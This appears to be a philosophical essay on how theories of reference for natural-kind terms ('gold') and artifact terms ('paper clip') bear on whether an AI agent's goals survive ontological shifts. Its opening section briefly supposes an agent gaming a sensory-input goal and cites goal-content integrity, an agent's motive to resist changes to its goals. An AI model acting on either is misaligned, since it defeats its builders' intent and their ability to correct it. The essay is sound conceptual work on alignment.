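# Natural-Kind Terms, Artifact Terms and the Stability of AI Goals

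## The question and the ideas it needs

Philosophers of language ask how words come to stand for things in the world, and AI safety researchers ask how an AI agent could keep the same goal as it learns more about the world. Both questions arise when someone states a goal using a word for a kind of thing. Some of these words, such as "gold", are natural-kind terms, which stand for groupings that exist whether or not anyone recognises them. Others, such as "paper clip", are artifact terms, which stand for groupings of things that people make. Many philosophers hold that the two sorts of term connect with the world in different ways. If they are right, a change in an agent's picture of the world may affect a goal about gold differently from a goal about paper clips.

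Suppose the builders of two agents know the chemistry of about 1900 but no nuclear physics. They tell the first agent to make as much gold as it can and the second to make as many paper clips as it can. Both agents model the world as a collection of indivisible atoms. In that model, gold is one kind of atom, and a paper clip is a piece of steel wire bent into a double loop. Both agents then learn much more physics than their builders knew. They discover that atoms have parts and that these parts don't behave like small solid objects. Their best model of the world no longer treats atoms as basic objects. What should each agent make now?

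Most people would readily say that the agent with the gold goal should make whatever the old samples turned out to be, which is a metal whose atoms have 79 protons. The paper clip case is less clear. Facts about protons don't seem to affect whether a bent wire holds a few sheets together, so perhaps the second agent can carry on as before. But no fact about protons will help it decide a doubtful case, such as a clip too small for any sheet of paper, or a billion clips on a planet where nobody will ever have papers to hold. Are goals about artifacts therefore more fragile under scientific change than goals about natural kinds? If so, what follows for a machine that pursues one?

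### Goals inside a model of the world

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what there is. Computer scientists use the word more narrowly, for what Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy, describes as the way a particular system represents reality. An agent's ontology, in this sense, is the set of basic objects and properties it uses to model the world. These are atoms and forces for the two agents above, and shelves and boxes for a warehouse robot.

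A goal has to be stated in terms of this stock. The standard way to do this is with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, so that the agent can choose the actions from which it expects the highest numbers. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that if the rule takes its states from the agent's own ontology, the agent may be unable to apply the rule after replacing that ontology. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. The new ontology may not include them at all, which would leave the agent with nothing to apply its rule to.

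Such a change in an agent's ontology is an ontological shift. De Blanc, who had discussed the ideas with Roko Mijic in 2009, named the trouble that follows an "ontological crisis". He proposed a mathematical map between the old model and the new as a first remedy. Others soon used the phrase for people as well. The wiki of LessWrong, an internet forum on reasoning and AI, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubted that this was a good one, because a world of gods, selves, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world with no gods. Even a shattering change of belief can leave most of the basic categories in place, whereas a move from people and objects to particles replaces nearly all of them.

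A shift can also happen without new physics. In *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that an agent would probably run into the difficulty much earlier, when it found a more efficient way to represent things it already knew about. The common-sense repair, which he calls "utility rebinding" (rebinding for short), is for the agent to restate its old goal in the terms of its new ontology. For example, an agent that discovers nuclei decides that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and rewrites any goal about carbon to match.

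An agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own sensory input, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc considered this and found it unsatisfactory. Builders care about what an agent does to the world, and its input is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate. A gold-making agent with such a goal could be satisfied by a picture of gold held up to its camera. The goals that matter here concern things outside the agent, which is why theories of reference are relevant.

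### Reference, extension and two sorts of kind

A term's reference is the relation between the term and the things in the world it stands for. The term's extension is everything it applies to, so the extension of "gold" includes flecks in river beds that nobody will ever find.

The chemical elements are the usual examples of natural kinds, since gold differed from iron before anyone could tell them apart. Philosophers disagree about how many other groupings are natural kinds, and some doubt that any are. An artifact kind is a grouping of made things, such as chairs or paper clips. Paper clips come in steel, brass and plastic and in several shapes, and no inner structure sets them apart from other small objects. On many accounts, they share a function or the intentions of their makers.

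Two views of how a term gets its reference will matter most. Descriptivists hold that a term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it, so "gold" would refer to whatever is yellow, heavy, easy to beat into leaf and slow to tarnish. On the causal-historical theory, the description plays a much smaller role. People applied the word to certain samples and others learned it from them, and the word refers to those samples and anything that shares their nature, even if none of these speakers knows what that nature is.

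If the causal-historical theory is right, "gold" stood for the element with 79 protons long before anyone had heard of protons, and the gold agent is correcting its description of an unchanged target when it rebinds its goal. If descriptivism is right, a new description may give the agent a new target. Speakers can also practise deference, which means using a word with the intention that experts, or the facts, determine what it applies to. Most people who buy a gold ring do this, but a program with a fixed list of features does not.

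The builders' word "gold" is also different from whatever symbol has the corresponding role inside the machine. A theory of reference may establish what the builders asked for without establishing whether anything in the machine tracks it.

### What "fragile" can mean

The worst that can happen to a term in a goal is reference failure, the discovery that the term never referred to anything. Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent whose task is to find somebody's sister when there is no sister. Another of his examples is a machine built in the Middle Ages by people who want to eradicate disease and believe that witches cause it. The machine kills supposed witches until it discovers that the level of disease has not changed. It can still work against disease, which is real, because killing witches was only a means to that end, whereas the agent looking for the sister has no such further goal.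 Rebinding the term "witches" itself looks hopeless, because it is hard to see what could justify a step from "witches" to "bacteria and viruses".

A term can have an empty extension without reference failure. Before anyone made the first paper clip, the term "paper clip" would have applied to nothing, but an inventor could still have known what would count as one.

A term can also keep referring while its extension splits or shifts. Suppose the gold agent learns about neutrons. The gold that people dig up has 118 of them in each nucleus. Gold-198 has one more, behaves the same way chemically, and loses half its atoms to mercury in under three days. Chemists count it as gold, but it is less clear whether an agent stockpiling gold should. Arbital raises the same question about carbon-14 and compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once it is clear that minds have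 parts, somebody has to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. The choice may remain open even when all the facts are known, because whoever redraws the boundary is deciding what to value. The hardest case is a reference split, in which a term turns out to have covered two or more kinds and past use does not determine which of them it refers to.

An agent can also stop pursuing what a term refers to even though nothing has gone wrong with the term. Dai describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects, which its utility function takes as input. When a prankster "upgrades" the model to particle physics, it no longer contains the inputs the function requires, and the program crashes. The coins are still there and "spare change" still refers to them, but nothing links the robot's utility function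 to its new model.

A crash is fairly harmless. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 table in which the philosopher Stuart Armstrong ranked the dangers of an ontological crisis. He saw no danger if the AI could no longer make sense of the world, very high danger if its goal was scrambled but it could still act on it, and the greatest danger if the goal became very noisy, because that would be hard for people to detect. An agent may also keep running but stop acting on almost all of the world it now believes in, as in Arbital's example of a machine that maximises diamond.

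Evidence about one of these problems often isn't evidence about another. Even if someone proved that "spare change" keeps its reference through every revolution in physics, Dai's robot would still crash.

### The orthogonality thesis

Much of the interest in the question comes from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form, and one of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent in this sense need not be wise or decent. He allows that a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to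 be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also claims only that the combinations are possible, and they could still be very hard to build.

Learning poses a problem for this claim. A highly intelligent agent usually becomes so by learning, and if some goals cannot survive that learning, then not every goal can be combined with high intelligence, at least when it is reached that way. In *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, Gillis reached a similar conclusion about paper clips, arguing that an AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to drift in its values.

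How much damage this would do depends on the version of the thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He does not claim that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent changes. An agent that came into existence with the correct physics in its model, and with gold defined in terms of that physics, would support his version for gold even if no agent that started with the physics of 1900 could ever reach that state. Reference failure need not refute him either, since he allows for impossible goals. For example, an agent could set out to disprove a basic rule of classical logic, and would soon see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent.

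But his argument rests on a premise that is in dispute here. He reasons that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and that there are theoretical designs for agents that maximise whatever signal they receive. In a footnote he sets aside the question of what it takes to measure a goal, and with it the problem of how symbols in a machine come to be about anything (the symbol grounding problem). These questions make up most of the difficulty for an agent whose model of the world has just stopped including atoms.

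Bostrom gives part of an answer. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from alteration. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Citing de Blanc, he notes that when an agent's ontology changes, it might translate its old representation of a goal into the new ontology. This gives the agent a motive to rebind its terms, but not a method for doing so. Where a term has split, an agent trying to keep its goal may find two equally good candidates for that goal.

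### Changes in theory and changes in practice

All the changes that affected the gold agent and the paper-clip agent came from physics. Artifact terms seem more exposed to changes in what people make and do. Pärnpuu treats a shift to a finer-grained theory, as from atoms to their parts, as a separate problem from a change in social context. One of his examples of social change is the word "person", which in some societies a few hundred years ago did not cover slaves. If engineers of the time had built a machine around that concept, people today would regard the machine as a disaster.

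His reason for the separation is that an agent can find out what a social concept covers by observing how people talk and behave, but it cannot learn undiscovered physics that way. People's talk and behaviour give a social concept its content. If that is right, a goal about paper clips has a source of correction and a source of instability that a goal about gold lacks.

When governments stopped redeeming banknotes in gold, the metal in their vaults was still gold. Discoveries about the nucleus likewise seem not to affect what counts as a paper clip. But if offices give up paper, or a manufacturer sells a magnetic strip under the old name, it is less clear what an agent should go on making. A comparison that considers only discoveries in physics may therefore make "paper clip" look more stable than it is. One that counts every change of office habit against "paper clip" but ignores what goldsmiths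 do would make "gold" look too stable, since jewellers sell as gold an alloy that is one quarter other metals.

The two sorts of change are not sharply distinct, and Pärnpuu expects most real cases to involve more than one kind of problem. Plastic paper clips exist because chemists learned to make polymers, so a laboratory discovery can change what "paper clip" applies to by changing what factories make.

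## How natural-kind terms keep their reference when theories change

Most people would tell the gold agent to keep making whatever the old samples turned out to be. Whether following this advice would preserve the agent's original goal or give it a new one depends on how the word "gold" got its reference.

### When a new theory looks like a new subject

Immanuel Kant wrote that anyone who has the concept of gold needs no further experience to know that gold is a yellow metal. Saul Kripke took up this remark in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures he gave in January 1970, when he extended his attack on descriptivism from people's names to words for substances and other natural kinds. Few descriptivists in Kripke's time relied so heavily on one or two properties. Many held that speakers associate a cluster of properties with a word, and that the word applies to anything that has enough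 of them.

A chemist in 1900 describes gold as a heavy yellow element with indivisible atoms, and a physicist today describes it as matter whose nuclei contain 79 protons. If each description determines what its user is talking about, the two may be talking about different things. In that case, the chemist's claim that gold atoms have no parts might not contradict the physicist's claim that they do. If the referent must fit the whole description, the chemist was talking about nothing, because no gold atom is indivisible. A cluster theorist can avoid that result by dropping indivisibility from the cluster, but then has to decide how many properties can be dropped before the term refers to something else.

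Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, discussed a related view, on which "gold" means whatever passes the tests for gold in use at the time. Every improvement in testing would then change the gold agent's target. Its builders could prevent this by making the tests of 1900 permanent, but the agent would then accept any counterfeit that passed them.

### From a sample to a community

Kripke called his account a better picture rather than a theory. It begins with a "baptism", in which someone picks out some pieces of stuff and declares that gold is the substance almost all of them are made of. He admits that this is artificial, since several peoples may have discovered gold independently. Nobody at the baptism has to know what the substance is. The words "almost all" allow for a few lumps of pyrite in the pile, which later speakers can reject as not really gold.

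People then recognise new pieces of gold by whatever seems typical of the sample, such as its colour. Later research may show that these marks were misleading. Kripke imagines that the air around the world's gold mines causes an optical illusion and that gold is really blue. If people discovered this, the newspapers would announce that gold had turned out to be blue, not that gold does not exist. A thing can also have the marks without being gold. Pyrite looks like gold to an untrained eye, but it does not share the nature of the samples, which physicists eventually identified as having the atomic number 79. Kripke argues that if they are right, nothing could be gold without having that atomic number. He also denies that the discovery changed the meaning of "gold", because people had been using the word for a kind of thing whose nature they could investigate.

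Most people who use a natural-kind term were not present at its baptism. They learned it from other speakers, who had learned it from others, and this chain connects their use to the original samples. To continue the chain, each new speaker has to intend to use the word for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not continued the chain. But speakers can be mistaken about where they learned a word without changing what it refers to. A man who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator still refers to the orator, even if he wrongly remembers learning the name from someone who used it for a German spy.

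Putnam added a role for experts. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell the difference and he relied on them. Similarly, some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few know how to test the metal. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and it is the standard account of deference.

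### Twin Earth

Deference cannot explain every case, because there was a time when nobody knew the chemistry of water. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth and has people who speak English. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that an ordinary speaker on Earth at that date was already referring to H2O when he said "water", while his counterpart on Twin Earth, who had the same thoughts and feelings, was referring to XYZ. Chemists would have needed about fifty years to find this out. Since the two men were in the same state of mind, Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head" and that a speaker's state of mind alone cannot determine what his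 words refer to.

According to Putnam, a speaker who points at a glass and calls its contents water means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as most of what people around him call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, he withdraws the example. Two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and it may take a great deal of research to establish whether they do. A man in 1750 who called a flask of XYZ from Twin Earth water would therefore have been wrong by what he himself meant by "water".

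To explain why others can correct a speaker's use of a word, Putnam imagines a piece of metal that passed every test Archimedes had for gold but is not gold. He claims that the Greek word for gold did not apply to it even in Archimedes's day. Someone with modern equipment could have shown Archimedes that the piece behaved unlike the rest of his gold, perhaps by melting it and separating it into two metals. Putnam expects that Archimedes would then have doubted the piece himself, and would have rejected it on learning that it had a different structure. If Archimedes had replied that such differences didn't matter, his word would have followed another rule. Putnam grants that nobody can be certain about ancient Greek, but he sees no serious doubt about present-day English. The theory therefore rests on the empirical claim that speakers are willing to let hidden facts overrule their tests, and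 psychologists have since examined that claim in studies of ordinary people.

### What a goal gains

Suppose the gold agent fills a warehouse with pyrite and discovers its mistake years later. If its goal has the same reference as its builders' word, the pyrite never counted towards the goal, and the agent should disregard it and start again. The agent was aiming at gold the whole time but had false beliefs about which things were gold. The same reasoning applies to deeper discoveries, such as the discovery of the nucleus, after which the agent can rebind its goal without adopting a different one.

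The agent gets this benefit only if it treats its tests as evidence that something has the same nature as the samples. If its program equates gold with whatever passes the tests, the warehouse full of pyrite met the agent's goal, whatever the builders meant.

A less welcome consequence of Twin Earth is that two agents with identical programs can have different goals. Suppose each agent has to make more of the metal in its sample drawer. One drawer contains gold, and the other contains a different element that passes all the same tests. Nobody could discover the difference in their goals by reading their code. Someone who swapped the drawers before the agents examined them would also swap the goals. Builders who want to preserve such a goal have to protect the agent's connection to the samples as well as its program.

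Samples can also turn out to be mixed. Kripke says that if a sample contains two quite different substances, people may decide that there are two kinds of gold or may drop the word, and he gives no rule for choosing. Putnam mentions jade, a name that covers two minerals. If the samples have nothing in common beneath the surface, he thinks their surface properties determine what the term refers to, as with some diseases that have turned out to be only a set of symptoms. Reference can even fail when every sample is of one kind. Suppose chemists with samples of gold wrongly conclude from a faulty instrument that the samples cannot be gold, and announce a new metal. Kripke says that in a case of this form the supposed new kind does not exist.

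An agent with a goal about gold would need instructions for all these outcomes. The causal-historical theory describes how human speakers tend to respond to them, but where speakers differ, it leaves the agent's choice open.

### Which kind does a sample select?

Pointing at samples does not settle which kind a name refers to, even if every sample is pure gold. Each gold nugget is also a metal, a solid, an element, a valuable object and a member of the odd group of things that are either gold or pyrite. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin word for "as", because the person doing the naming has to pick out the nuggets as gold rather than as metal.

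Kripke had met a version of the problem in Peter Geach's work. Geach held that every act of pointing is ambiguous until the speaker adds a general term, as in "that man". Kripke took no final position, but he pointed out that the added term could be false. Dobbin might turn out not to be a horse, and the guests Lot named might be angels rather than men. Putnam's account already includes a general term, since his speaker points at "this liquid". It also includes the word "important", and he concedes that which properties are important depends on people's interests. "Water" can mean pure H2O or the stuff in Lake Michigan, depending on the purpose. He also says it depends on the context whether animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have a silicon chemistry are tigers.

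Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, in *Language and Reality* (1987), responded to the qua problem with a hybrid theory. The person who introduces a term has to associate it with a description that determines the general sort of thing in question, and causal contact with samples then determines which kind of that sort the term refers to. This answers the qua problem but brings back a little descriptivism and some of its risk, because the naming may fail if none of the samples fits the description.

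In *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms* (2000), P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed that a speaker uses foils and a set of familiar properties, as well as samples, to fix a term's reference. Foils are things the term is not supposed to cover. The term picks out the inner structure that all the samples share, that the foils lack, and that helps to cause the familiar properties. With brass and pyrite as foils, "gold" can mean neither "metal" nor "gold or pyrite".

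This is an improvement, but it leaves some cases unsettled. The gold atoms in the drawer all match in their number of neutrons as well as their number of protons. The number of neutrons barely affects gold's colour or resistance to tarnish, but neutrons supply more than half of its weight, and people recognise gold partly by weight. Unless the samples or the foils include gold-198, which has one extra neutron, the theory does not clearly determine whether an agent should make it.

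The philosopher David Lewis proposed that reference depends partly on something outside the speaker. On his view, when several candidates fit what speakers believe equally well, a word refers to the most natural one, roughly the one that is easiest to define in terms of fundamental physics. The element gold is more natural than the grouping "gold or pyrite", so "gold" refers to the element. Chalmers, in *Twentieth Excursus*, accepts that naturalness has some influence but doubts that it works independently of speakers. If it did, it could override their considered judgments, and "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle whose borders everyone gets wrong. Informed speakers already judge that "gold" applies to the element alone, so Chalmers concludes that a preference for natural kinds is part of what speakers associate with the word. He makes the same argument about causation, which leads to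 causal descriptivism, the view that speakers' descriptions include something like "whatever is responsible for our use of this word".

If Chalmers is right, the difference between the two theories of reference matters less to a goal than it first appears. A goal can survive a change of theory even if a description fixes what it refers to, provided the description refers to samples and leaves their nature to be discovered. But the preference for natural kinds then comes from the speakers, and an agent without it could start from the same samples and apply the goal to new cases quite differently.

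### Newton's "mass"

The gold agent can at least open a drawer and examine what is in it. Many scientific terms have no comparable drawer, and Isaac Newton's "mass" is the standard example. Hartry Field (1973), in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, asked what the word had referred to, given that Einstein's theory of relativity contains two candidates. One is rest mass (also called proper mass), m, which is the same for every observer. The other is relativistic mass, M, which grows with a body's speed v according to the formula

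M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth goes round the Sun, M exceeds m by about five parts in a billion, far too little for Newton to have noticed. At six tenths of the speed of light it is 25 per cent larger.

Newton's followers believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass makes the first belief true and the second false, and rest mass does the reverse. Nothing in earlier usage favours one quantity over the other. Field concluded that "mass", as Newtonians used it, did not determinately refer to either. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, it partially referred to both.

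This idea, partial denotation, comes with a rule for judging old statements. A statement is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true on both, so it is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true on one reading and false on the other, so it is neither true nor false. The two Newtonian beliefs taken together are false, since neither reading makes both of them true. Under Field's rule, most of what earlier physicists said is still true or false, even though they had not chosen between concepts that nobody had yet distinguished.

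Suppose builders who know only Newton's physics tell an agent to give a space probe as much mass as it can. The agent can do this by speeding the probe up if "mass" means relativistic mass, but not if it means rest mass. Splitting the term's reference evenly between the two quantities is not enough for a goal, because it does not tell the agent whether to fire the engines. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, would select terms by whether their supposed referents can be specified within the range where the theory is accurate. But an agent that can reach six tenths of the speed of light needs an answer outside the range where Newton's theory works.

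Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, drew a more radical lesson from such terms. Students learn "mass" along with "force" and "weight", through laboratory exercises and laws such as "force equals mass times acceleration", rather than from a definition or a single example. They therefore learn the words and the theory together. Kuhn held that when scientists give up the theory, they in effect rebaptize a whole group of connected terms, and that reference stays fixed only between these episodes. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms*, a paper on Kuhn's dispute with Putnam, accepts that the reference of such terms can change, but finds that nobody has conclusively shown that a change of theory brings a change of reference.

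Kuhn's case is strongest for words that people can learn only through a theory. Goldsmiths used "gold" long before atomic theory existed, and they could have kept using it if that theory had collapsed. The gold agent is therefore less vulnerable to Kuhn's difficulty than the agent with the probe, although it might face that difficulty if its builders had taught it "gold" only as an entry in a table of elements.

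### Discovery and decision

Physicists eventually settled on a meaning for "mass" by adopting a convention, not by discovering what Newton had been referring to. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov translates a passage in which Einstein recommends keeping to rest mass because no clear definition can be given for relativistic mass. In *On the concept of mass in relativity*, Brown (2007) reported that the use of relativistic mass had declined over the previous fifteen years. He attributed the decline to the habits of particle physicists and to journal articles, in a debate over which definition was more logical and less confusing for beginners.

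Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), argued that this happens with ordinary natural-kind terms too. He held that before the relevant research, it is often indeterminate whether a word covers some unusual case. Scientists then draw a sharper line, so an apparent discovery about what the word already covered is partly a decision about what it will cover from then on. Heavy water, for example, contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. It freezes at nearly four degrees Celsius and is poisonous to animals in large amounts. It is water if having the right elements in the right proportions is enough, but much less clearly so if the word covers only what behaves like the stuff in rivers. Someone who pointed at a glass of water in 1750 and called it "water" did not settle which of these the word meant.

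Kripke takes the opposite view of such cases. He says that when biologists deny that whales are fish, they simply correct the layman, who need not have had a different concept of a fish. LaPorte's position seems more plausible for whales, since people had long applied "fish" to many kinds of sea creatures and could have kept the word for all of them. But his thesis matters much less for the pyrite case. No reasonable way of making the old word "gold" more precise would have included pyrite, so the agent with the full warehouse was still mistaken. LaPorte casts doubt on where a term's border lies, which may be enough to cause trouble for an agent that maximises something, because it has a reason to seek out borderline cases if they are easy to produce.

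In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré challenged the assumption that there is one best place to draw a kind's border. He defended "promiscuous realism", the view that things share many real similarities and that people with different purposes can be equally correct in classifying them by different ones. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but a gardener asked to plant lilies makes no mistake about nature by leaving them out. Dupré likewise argued that biology does not require ordinary speakers to stop counting whales as fish.

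Later philosophy of biology partly supports him. Güngör (2023), in *Artifact Concept Pluralism*, notes that philosophers now commonly accept that species have no unique genetic essences, because they are always evolving. Güngör also notes that pluralists recognise several ways of grouping organisms into species. An agent told to protect a species might therefore find that its samples belong to several overlapping groups, each of which some biologists use for good reasons.

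*Meaning Spaces*, an essay on instability of reference, argues that either theory of meaning can go with stable or unstable reference, and distinguishes sparse from dense spaces of possible meanings. The chemical elements are about as sparse as kinds get, because an atom can have 79 protons or 80 but nothing in between. A small error in describing gold is unlikely to make the description fit a neighbouring element, whereas animal populations shade into one another, so a slightly different definition of a species can change which animals belong to it. Much of the stability that philosophers found in "gold" may therefore come from how sparse the elements are rather than from how the word refers.

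### Do natural-kind terms form a class?

The causal-historical theory has been very influential. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman, "We're all externalists now", meaning that philosophers generally accept that things outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words mean. A philosopher can accept this and still doubt that "gold", "water" and "tiger" belong to a special class of words that refer in their own way.

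Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss pressed this doubt in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2018). They argued that Kripke's and Putnam's accounts assume that each natural kind has a hidden microscopic essence that makes its members what they are. Philosophers of science have largely given up this view. A popular replacement treats a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Häggqvist and Wikforss thought this replacement was only partly right and could not support the theory of reference. If a kind has no single essence to fix what its name refers to, speakers' descriptions may have to help determine the extension of natural-kind terms, as with other general terms.

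Panu Raatikainen replied in *Natural Kind Terms Again* (2021) that these critics had conflated separate questions. A philosopher can reject microscopic essences and still hold that speakers refer successfully to things they are ignorant or wrong about. The older objections to descriptivism would then still apply. Carl Hoefer and Genoveva Martí, in *Water Has a Microstructural Essence After All* (2019), defended the traditional view of water against critics who point out that liquid water is a changing mixture of molecules and ions rather than a collection of identical H2O molecules.

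Raatikainen's reply preserves what the gold agent most needs, which is to be able to aim at gold even when it is wrong about what gold is. The reply does not show that all the usual natural-kind terms protect an agent equally well. Putnam allowed for a continuous range of cases, from substances with one hidden structure to diseases with none. An agent told to eliminate tuberculosis can keep tracking the same bacterium however much medical theory changes. If it were instead told to eliminate a disease that doctors recognise only by its symptoms, it would have little to go on except the description, even though the names of the two diseases look like the same sort of word.

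## What fixes the reference of artifact terms

The gold agent can study the samples in its drawer and use them to correct its beliefs about gold. The paper-clip agent has samples too, but a chemist who studied them would find ordinary steel, which is also used to make nails. If this agent can use its samples to correct its idea of a paper clip, it must rely on something other than their chemistry. Philosophers have disagreed for about fifty years over what that could be, and some think no such thing exists.

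### Pencils that turn out to be alive

Putnam believed that words such as "pencil", "chair" and "bottle" get their reference in the same way as "gold". He argued from a story by Rogers Albritton in which people cut open some pencils and find nerves and organs under an electron microscope. They then watch pencils spawn and the young grow to full size. In the story, every pencil that has ever existed is like this. Putnam thought that people would describe this as the discovery that pencils are organisms. If so, "pencils are artifacts" isn't true by definition, since a discovery could overturn it.

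He then imagined the creatures on Twin Earth, with Earth's pencils left as they are, and said the creatures would only pass for pencils. So the reference of "pencil" depends on the nature of the local examples, whatever speakers believe about them. If "paper clip" works this way, the paper-clip agent, like the gold agent, can be badly wrong about clips while still aiming at them.

Putnam hedged this claim. He granted that people think they know roughly what it takes to be a pencil, so after the discovery some might say that there are no pencils. They would be using "pencil" as what he called a one-criterion word, which applies to whatever meets a certain test. He thought that such words tend to shift to the other use, and that the other use already predominates for artifact terms. The exceptions are words like "hunter", which means someone who hunts. "Paper clip" looks closer to "hunter"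 than "pencil" does, because its two parts describe what the object does.

Schwartz replied in *Putnam on Artifacts* (1978) that the creatures have the shape of pencils and can write. A speaker who takes "pencil" to mean a writing tool of that shape would therefore call them pencils too, unless their definition also required pencils to be artifacts. So the story doesn't show that samples matter more than descriptions. Schwartz also denied that artifacts have anything comparable to gold's atomic number. Whatever feature all known pencils share, the next one might lack it, just as someone who has seen ten thousand steel paper clips might next see a plastic one. *Pencils Have a Point* (Marconi, 2013) follows the later debate.

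Schwartz's best argument is clearest in his reply to an even stranger story by James Nelson. In the story, pencils are alien devices for manipulating people, and nobody has ever written with one, though the aliens have also made people believe that they have. Nelson thought that "pencil" would still refer to the devices. Schwartz replied that people would soon want something to write with, put graphite into wooden sticks, and say that they had real pencils at last. They would still use the old description of a pencil after rejecting every old sample.

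Marconi agrees with Schwartz, arguing that people who learned that all cats were robots might well go on calling them cats, because they couldn't produce a genuine cat. If their pencils turned out to be something else, however, they could easily produce a genuine pencil. So a description fixes the reference of "pencil", whereas samples fix the reference of "gold". On this view, if the clips in the agent's drawer proved to be alien transmitters, the agent should discard them and make genuine clips out of wire.

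Some philosophers resist concluding from these examples that artifact terms are a special class of words. Bianchi, in *Kind terms and semantic uniformity*, finds it highly dubious that pencils lack a common nature, and argues that "pencil" could refer in the same way as "gold" even if they lacked one. Soavi (2009), in *Antirealism and Artefact Kinds*, discusses the view that artifact kinds aren't real kinds, and answers that a thing can owe its existence to human thought and still be just as real. Even if both are right, someone still has to specify the common nature of paper clips.

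### Function as the hidden nature

The obvious candidate is function, which Hilary Kornblith proposed in *Referring to Artifacts* (1980). He did not make clear whether he meant what a thing can do, what its maker intended it to do, or something else. He also argued that a speaker can refer to an artifact kind while knowing almost nothing about it. If a Martian finds a doorstop on Earth and says, "Let's call the kind this belongs to 'glug'," then according to Kornblith "glug" refers to doorstops. The Martian could presumably find out later what glugs are for, much as physicists found out what makes something gold.

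Marconi doubts that the Martian has named doorstops. Suppose the object he named was a block of iron and the Martian next finds a wooden wedge. He has no reason to call it a glug, though he may well apply the word to other iron blocks that never held a door. This is the qua problem again, since the block is also a weight, a lump of iron and a possible weapon. Kornblith could reply that the Martian means whatever kind the makers had in mind, as an archaeologist might when she names a puzzling object from a lost city. Marconi accepts that people can do this but classes it as deference, because the makers' way of sorting things, not the object's features, then fixes the reference.

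Function is also a rather poor guide to how people use ordinary artifact terms. Before 1950 companies produced Aspirin to relieve pain. They now produce it to prevent blood clots as well, yet nobody thinks "Aspirin" has come to name a different kind of tablet. English speakers count an armchair as a chair, while French speakers would never call one a *chaise*, and it would be odd to conclude that the French are mistaken about the nature of chairs.

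Marconi thinks artifact terms are governed by an artifact's "point", meaning its role in the lives of the people who use it. The function of reading glasses is to bring near objects into focus, but their point is mostly reading, which people in a modern society can hardly do without. Nobody could work that out from the lenses. Similarly, an alien that doesn't eat through a mouth might study every fork on Earth and decide that forks belong to a ritual. To correct the mistake, it would have to study people at dinner. A paper-clip agent that wanted to know its goal better would likewise do better to study how people in an office use paper clips than to study the clips themselves.

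Marconi concludes that the reference of artifact words isn't always fixed in the same way. "Aspirin" refers to whatever has the right chemistry. By the same reasoning, "bronze" does too, although the people who first made bronze knew no chemistry. An agent told to make bronze is therefore in much the same position as the gold agent. "Chair", "boat" and "oven" cover things that resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no essence. Whether a new cooking appliance counts as an oven may depend on how companies market it. "Screwdriver" has a fairly definite criterion that every competent speaker knows, and "Pearsall mousetrap" has one that anybody can look up in a 1968 patent.

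"Paper clip" probably belongs with "screwdriver", since the materials and shapes vary within limits and the job stays the same. If so, comparing gold with paper clips can't stand in for comparing all natural-kind terms with all artifact terms, because the artifact term "bronze" would be grouped with "gold".

### What the maker meant it to do

Lynne Rudder Baker, among others, held that an artifact's kind depends on its proper function, and that its makers' intentions determine that function. On this account, something is a paper clip if someone made it to hold sheets of paper together. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, points out that if actual capacities decided the matter, a broken screwdriver would no longer be a screwdriver, and a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok would be a wok. Classifying by intended function gets both cases right. It also means that a snapped paper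 clip is still a paper clip, and that an inventor's first can-opener is a can-opener even if it won't open cans.

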